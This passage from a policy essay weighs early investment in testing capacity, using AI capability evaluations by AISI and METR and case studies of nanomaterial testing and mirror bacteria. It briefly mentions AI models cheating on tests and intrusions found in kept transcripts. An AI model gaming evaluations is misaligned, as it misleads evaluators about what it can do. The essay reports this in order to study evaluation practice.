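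The exact rate is less certain than the direction. AISI's estimate had been eight months as recently as November 2025, and a larger token budget makes the trend steeper. A trend also cannot rule out a sudden jump. METR fell back on the long-term trend to judge GPT-5.6 Sol in June, only two months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far exceeded AISI's trend.

A long series of test results is therefore useful for deciding how soon to strengthen defences, but it is poor evidence that a particular model is safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart object mainly to using tests as evidence of safety, and they agree that tests can help society prepare. Gasser and colleagues propose that tests expire automatically, which would stop officials from relying on an outdated test to clear a new model. Evaluators should still run some old tests, because they need comparable results over many years to identify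 a trend.

### What lasts

Individual tasks stop being useful soonest, but a task that is too easy for the best models can still measure weaker ones. AISI uses its older cyber suite to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and no company can take back. It found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on the suite as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. AISI estimates that open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. This estimate gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have before an ability spreads beyond any company's control.

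Complete records of a test stay useful longer than its scores. METR could recalculate its result under three different rules because it knew what the model had done in each run. Anthropic found intrusions months after they happened because it had kept the transcripts. If an evaluator saves only a score, such as 35%, nobody can later work out how much of it came from cheating or whether a larger budget would have raised it.

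Software and secure computers also remain useful if someone maintains them. AISI has added tools to Inspect for reading long transcripts and deciding when further runs are no longer worthwhile. Skilled staff are still useful too, because they can notice when a result looks wrong and redesign a test that has become dangerous.

How an evaluator divides its early budget can therefore decide whether starting early is worthwhile. At the illustrative costs used earlier, it pays only if more than 40% of the early work survives. Suppose that 90% of the value of people, tools and records survives but only 10% of the value of test questions. An evaluator that spends 70% of its money on people, tools and records keeps

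0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

of the value of its work. One that spends 70% on questions keeps only 34%, and would have done better to wait.

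## Which lessons carry over to other technologies

People preparing for a technology that barely exists can't learn from several years of their own tests, the way AI evaluators can, so they have to borrow lessons from other fields. Several writers have tried to do this systematically, but their conclusions depend heavily on which cases they chose.

### How writers compare cases

The most direct attempt is AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), by a research group that studies the future of AI. The group wanted examples of people tackling a severe, complex problem decades ahead, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems, or feedback on whether their efforts were working. It gathered 20 leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about 30 minutes on each and rated it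 out of 10 on seven criteria. The overall score was a weighted average:

score = (20 × years in advance + 10 × lack of feedback + 5 × complexity of prediction + 3 × novelty + 2 × severity + 2 × specificity + 2 × lack of scientific concern) / 44

Korzekwa found no clear example. The highest-scoring case, early warnings about antibiotic resistance, received 7.11. For comparison, he gave 7.24 to Leó Szilárd, a physicist who tried in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret. He could not find enough information to score a 2006 conference on post-quantum cryptography.

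People preparing for these dangers also had more feedback than he expected. Swiss planners who fortified the Alps could watch other countries' wars, and officials preparing for Hurricane Katrina could study earlier hurricanes. AI Impacts suggested that either feedback is common and people preparing for advanced AI should get some too, or AI is unusual in offering little. Both now look partly right, because AI evaluators soon learn when a test is too easy or a model has cheated, but they have much less evidence about whether a high score predicts a catastrophe.

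The scores are unreliable. Lead time and lack of feedback make up 68% of the weight. The survey lists lead time as one of the two areas where the cases fell furthest short, but without the weights it was the area where they did best. Korzekwa's high estimates were on average 80% above his low ones, and more than half the cases could have scored higher than Szilárd's on the high estimate.

Half an hour is also too short to catch mistakes. The survey credits Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, with warning about resistance in a 1945 lecture, more than 20 years before anyone documented it. But Fleming said in that lecture that microbes had occasionally become resistant in patients' bodies.

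Under the survey's definition, an early effort also scores worse if it gets useful feedback, even though feedback makes it more likely to succeed. Seismologists preparing for a nuclear test ban, for example, would score worse for practising on earthquakes. The survey is therefore evidence that people rarely prepare well without feedback, but it provides little evidence of how often early preparation is worthwhile.

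In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked for case studies of standards that protect the public, and paid for most of them. The public list has 40 entries, on subjects including nuclear safeguards, bank capital rules, crash tests and doping controls in boxing. One describes how NASA prepared for the possibility that Apollo 11 would bring back life from the Moon. Karnofsky found the studies informative but published the list without conclusions of his own. The studies do not use a common scoring method, and most cover standards that were successfully established, so they are more useful for learning how a standard operates than for estimating how often attempts to create one succeed.

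*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, used fewer cases and drew firmer conclusions. It concentrated on moments when a different policy could have changed the outcome, and used documents from the time. One case was the internet, where researchers were writing about weak security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program got into 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day, but the underlying weaknesses remained as the network became commercial.

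Their tobacco and energy cases are closer to the problem of evaluating AI. Companies in both industries had good evidence of harm that outsiders could not see, but publicly emphasised doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers, for example, forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should use companies' expertise but have independent experts check their claims. They add that they are not suggesting AI companies have the same motives.

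They also give three short examples of regulation that worked, from pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. They warn that no two technologies are entirely alike, and that a government can enforce a building code within its borders much more easily than it can control software. The choice of cases is a larger weakness. Governments acted too late or too weakly in the three main cases and regulated successfully in the three short ones. None of the six involves officials preparing for a danger that never arrived, so the comparison can't be used to judge how often early action is wasted.

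### Capacity built after the harm

Many successful testing systems started late. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that other industries developed theirs in response to crises, and gives American drug and car safety as examples.

In 1902, Harvey Wiley, a government chemist, began feeding food preservatives to volunteers known as the "Poison Squad". His work came before the first federal food and drug law, passed in 1906, though Weidinger and colleagues connect it with the drug law of 1938. The 1938 law followed the deaths of more than 100 people who had taken a medicine made with a poisonous solvent. It required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

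Congress passed the main car safety law in 1966, after decades of rising deaths. The US road safety agency later estimated that safety measures saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Ideas about safety also changed with experience. Early efforts focused on bad driving, later ones on how well a car protected its occupants in a crash, and European rules eventually covered pedestrians too.

Testers could learn this way because car crashes are frequent and each one kills few people. People still died in the meantime. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968. Building testing capacity only after harm occurs is much less acceptable if the first accident could be worldwide.

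### Why successful early work is easier to find

Historians and policy writers are more likely to hear about early work that somebody later used. A forgotten committee that prepared for the wrong danger leaves little behind except its minutes. If p is the true share of early efforts that prove useful, a is the chance that a useful one is remembered, and b is the chance that a useless one is remembered, then the share of remembered efforts that were useful is

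p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose only 20% of early efforts prove useful, and people remember 90% of those and 10% of the rest. About 69% of the remembered efforts will then be useful ones. These figures are invented, but even a modest tendency to remember useful efforts more often than others can make early preparation look much more reliable than it is.

People can also misremember successful precautions as unnecessary. Programmers spent years fixing software that could not handle dates after 1999, few serious failures followed, and some people decided there had never been a problem. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger.

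Researchers would do better to choose cases by what people feared at the start. They could, for example, list every technology that worried governments in 2000 and follow all of them, including the ones that came to nothing. Failures such as VEREX and the Orange Book help balance the record, but they were also large enough to leave an archive, which is why people remember them.

### Five questions to ask before borrowing a lesson

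Without a fair sample of cases, it is safer to ask whether the conditions that made an early effort work are present in the new case. Five questions cover most of them:

1. Can anyone measure the danger in a milder form now? AI evaluators can test weak models before strong ones exist, although the stronger ones may behave differently.
2. Is the lead time longer than the warning time? If not, people can save money by waiting.
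3. Who controls access to the thing being tested? AISI lost access to new models for 17 days even though its staff and tools were ready.
4. Is anyone bound to use the result? American agencies often bought computers without the security ratings that the government had paid to develop.
5. Will the method survive changes in the technology? The gene therapy questions of 1985 lasted for decades, while some AI tests have lasted about a year.

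If nobody can safely measure a technology's danger, even generous funding and strong legal powers won't produce a good test. The other problems are less serious. Lawmakers can create access or an obligation later, as the EU did for general-purpose AI. A test method that becomes outdated quickly makes preparation more expensive but may still be worth paying for.

### Engineered nanomaterials

Engineered nanomaterials are a useful case for these questions because governments began testing them before anyone knew how serious the danger was. They are particles, tubes or sheets with at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Manufacturers were already using them in sunscreens, coatings and clothing in the 2000s.

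The concern was that a familiar substance might behave differently as a very fine powder. For round particles,

surface area per gram = 6 / (density × diameter)

A gram of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, has a surface area of about 7.5 square metres if its particles are 200 nanometres across, and about 75 square metres if they are 20 nanometres across. Reactions with living tissue happen at the surface, so toxicologists could not assume that a safe weight of the coarse powder was also safe for the fine one.

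The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the test guidelines that chemical regulators in many countries use. It set up a working party on nanomaterials in 2006 and started a testing programme the next year. Governments and companies volunteered to test what became a list of 13 materials, including carbon nanotubes, silver, titanium dioxide and zinc oxide. They aimed to cover 59 properties and effects, from particle size to toxicity. The OECD published results for 11 materials in 2015.

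The programme's main conclusion was that most existing chemical tests could work for nanomaterials if laboratories changed how they prepared samples and measured doses. In 2013 the OECD's members agreed to regulate nanomaterials under their existing chemical laws, adapted where necessary. Environmental groups later complained that the published results were of little use for judging risk. The early laboratories had been testing materials while still working out their methods.

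The longer-lasting product was a set of new and revised guidelines.

| OECD guideline | What a laboratory measures | New or revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 318 | Whether particles stay dispersed in water | 2017 |
| 412 and 413 | Harm from inhaled particles, and how much material stays in the lungs | 2017–2018 |
| 125 | Particle size and the spread of sizes | 2022 |
| 124 | Surface area for a given volume | 2023 |

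Regulators already had a way to use these tests. Under a 1981 OECD agreement, member countries accept each other's chemical safety data if the laboratories followed OECD guidelines and rules of good practice. Since January 2020, EU law has also required companies to provide specific information about the nanoscale forms of chemicals they register. The US Environmental Protection Agency asked for less in 2017, when it told companies to report what they already knew about certain nanoscale chemicals but didn't make them run new tests.

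Even with an early start, some tests were not ready in time. The guideline for measuring particle size came more than two years after the EU's requirements took effect, even though nanomaterials are defined by their size. Companies had to use other methods until then. Developing an internationally agreed test took 10 to 15 years, far longer than bringing a new material to market.

The US Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory had a narrower job and could be useful sooner. The National Cancer Institute founded it in 2004 with NIST and the FDA to test nanoparticles meant for medicine. Its staff measured a particle's physical properties, then tested it on cells and blood, and finally in animals. They often found samples contaminated with bacterial toxins, which could make a harmless particle look dangerous. Several of the laboratory's methods became published standards in 2008, including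 one for checking whether particles damage red blood cells.

Developers used this laboratory voluntarily because its tests were free and the FDA required safety data before human trials. The laboratory therefore got access to products much more easily than AISI has, since AISI asks companies for unreleased models that they could legally sell without its tests.

Nanomaterials were well suited to measurement because researchers could give small doses to animals. In 2008 one team found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice, and in 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic. But a result for one powder may not apply to the same substance in another size or coating, so the measuring methods have remained more useful than many of the early results. Regulators would probably have developed similar methods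 eventually, but they would have started after many more products were on sale.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, and nearly all life uses the same form of each. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, which may be useful in drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of these opposite forms and be able to reproduce, but none exists. In December 2024 a group of scientists, several of whom had once hoped to create such an organism, warned in the journal *Science* against creating one. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

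They feared that immune systems would not recognise a mirror bacterium and that it would have few natural enemies. Other experts are less certain. Participants at a British government meeting, recorded in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), noted that the mismatch between the bacterium's molecules and its host's might also stop it from harming the host. They thought some existing antibiotics could treat an infection, though it would be impossible to treat a whole ecosystem. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) calls the concerns hypothetical and notes that researchers have not done the experiments needed to assess how mirror cells would interact with other life.

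Some of that work could be done safely. Peter Carr, who co-chaired the National Academies committee, said in *The Risks and Benefits of Synthetic Cells* (Frueh, 2026) that researchers could learn a lot from simpler synthetic cells. For example, they could learn how long the DNA of a cell that cannot reproduce lasts in the environment. But a cell that cannot reproduce is a poor stand-in for an organism that spreads. According to the National Academies, finding out whether mirror organisms have fewer natural enemies would require a fully working mirror system. The British meeting concluded that people would not understand many of the risks unless mirror life existed.

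The most informative test of mirror life could create the danger it is meant to assess. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. Carbon nanotubes don't pose this problem, because a test sample can't multiply. The argument's strength depends on how well a laboratory could contain the first organism, which nobody can check in advance either.

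This makes it hard to apply the rule the scientists proposed. According to *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* in Issues in Science and Technology, they said that nobody should create mirror bacteria without "compelling evidence for reassurance". Like Anthropic's rule from October 2024, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. If only a living mirror organism could supply the evidence, the rule amounts to a permanent ban. If evidence from molecules and simpler cells could be enough, someone has to decide beforehand how much of it is needed.

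The warning time is uncertain too. Participants at the British meeting mostly thought that mirror organisms were at least decades away, but did not rule out a breakthrough. They also said that scientists would first have to create an ordinary synthetic cell. In 2026 a University of Minnesota team announced one that can grow, copy its DNA and divide, though Frueh reports that nobody has yet built a full equivalent of a natural cell from scratch. Kalra and colleagues want governments to start now on laws and treaties because these take years. The meeting's participants wanted preparations in proportion to the low current likelihood. Early talks about rules take little enough money and effort to satisfy both groups.

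The main dispute about mirror-life research is when to stop. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes a proposal for "evidence gates", which are scientific milestones, chosen in advance, that would trigger a new assessment. Low-risk research could continue, while work towards cells that reproduce would be restricted. Kalra and colleagues think adapting the rules as the science advances offers little protection, because there are few reliable early warning signs. Gates could still help if the last one came well before the creation of a living mirror cell. A ban on making a mirror organism that reproduces would remain clear whatever method scientists used, whereas a list of restricted techniques would need regular updating.

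Nobody controls access to mirror biology the way an AI company controls access to its model. Funders have some influence. For example, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants related to mirror cells in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. But materials and skills are spread across many countries, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which to monitor.

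Scientists seem to be refraining from making mirror bacteria even without a binding rule. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to create them. A column in Mint, *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, attributes this to a small research community that agreed on the danger, pioneers willing to abandon their own work, and a lack of commercial investment or competition between states. But Kalra and colleagues warn that a country might pursue mirror life if it thought it could control the organism as a weapon, so they recommend open cooperation with China and other scientific powers.

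People can start developing ways to detect mirror life without creating it. Current health surveillance would miss mirror life because it recognises only molecules of the natural handedness. In October 2026 three researchers proposed a test in which fluorescent dyes would give off differently polarised light depending on whether they were attached to natural or mirror-image parts of a cell. News Maven's *Would you know how to distinguish a “mirror” cell* notes that they have not shown it works on mirror organisms. They plan to try it on harmless ordinary organisms, according to Newsbeast's *Τι είναι η «καθρεφτική ζωή»*. Those trials could show how often the test raises a false alarm, but not how often it would miss a real mirror cell.
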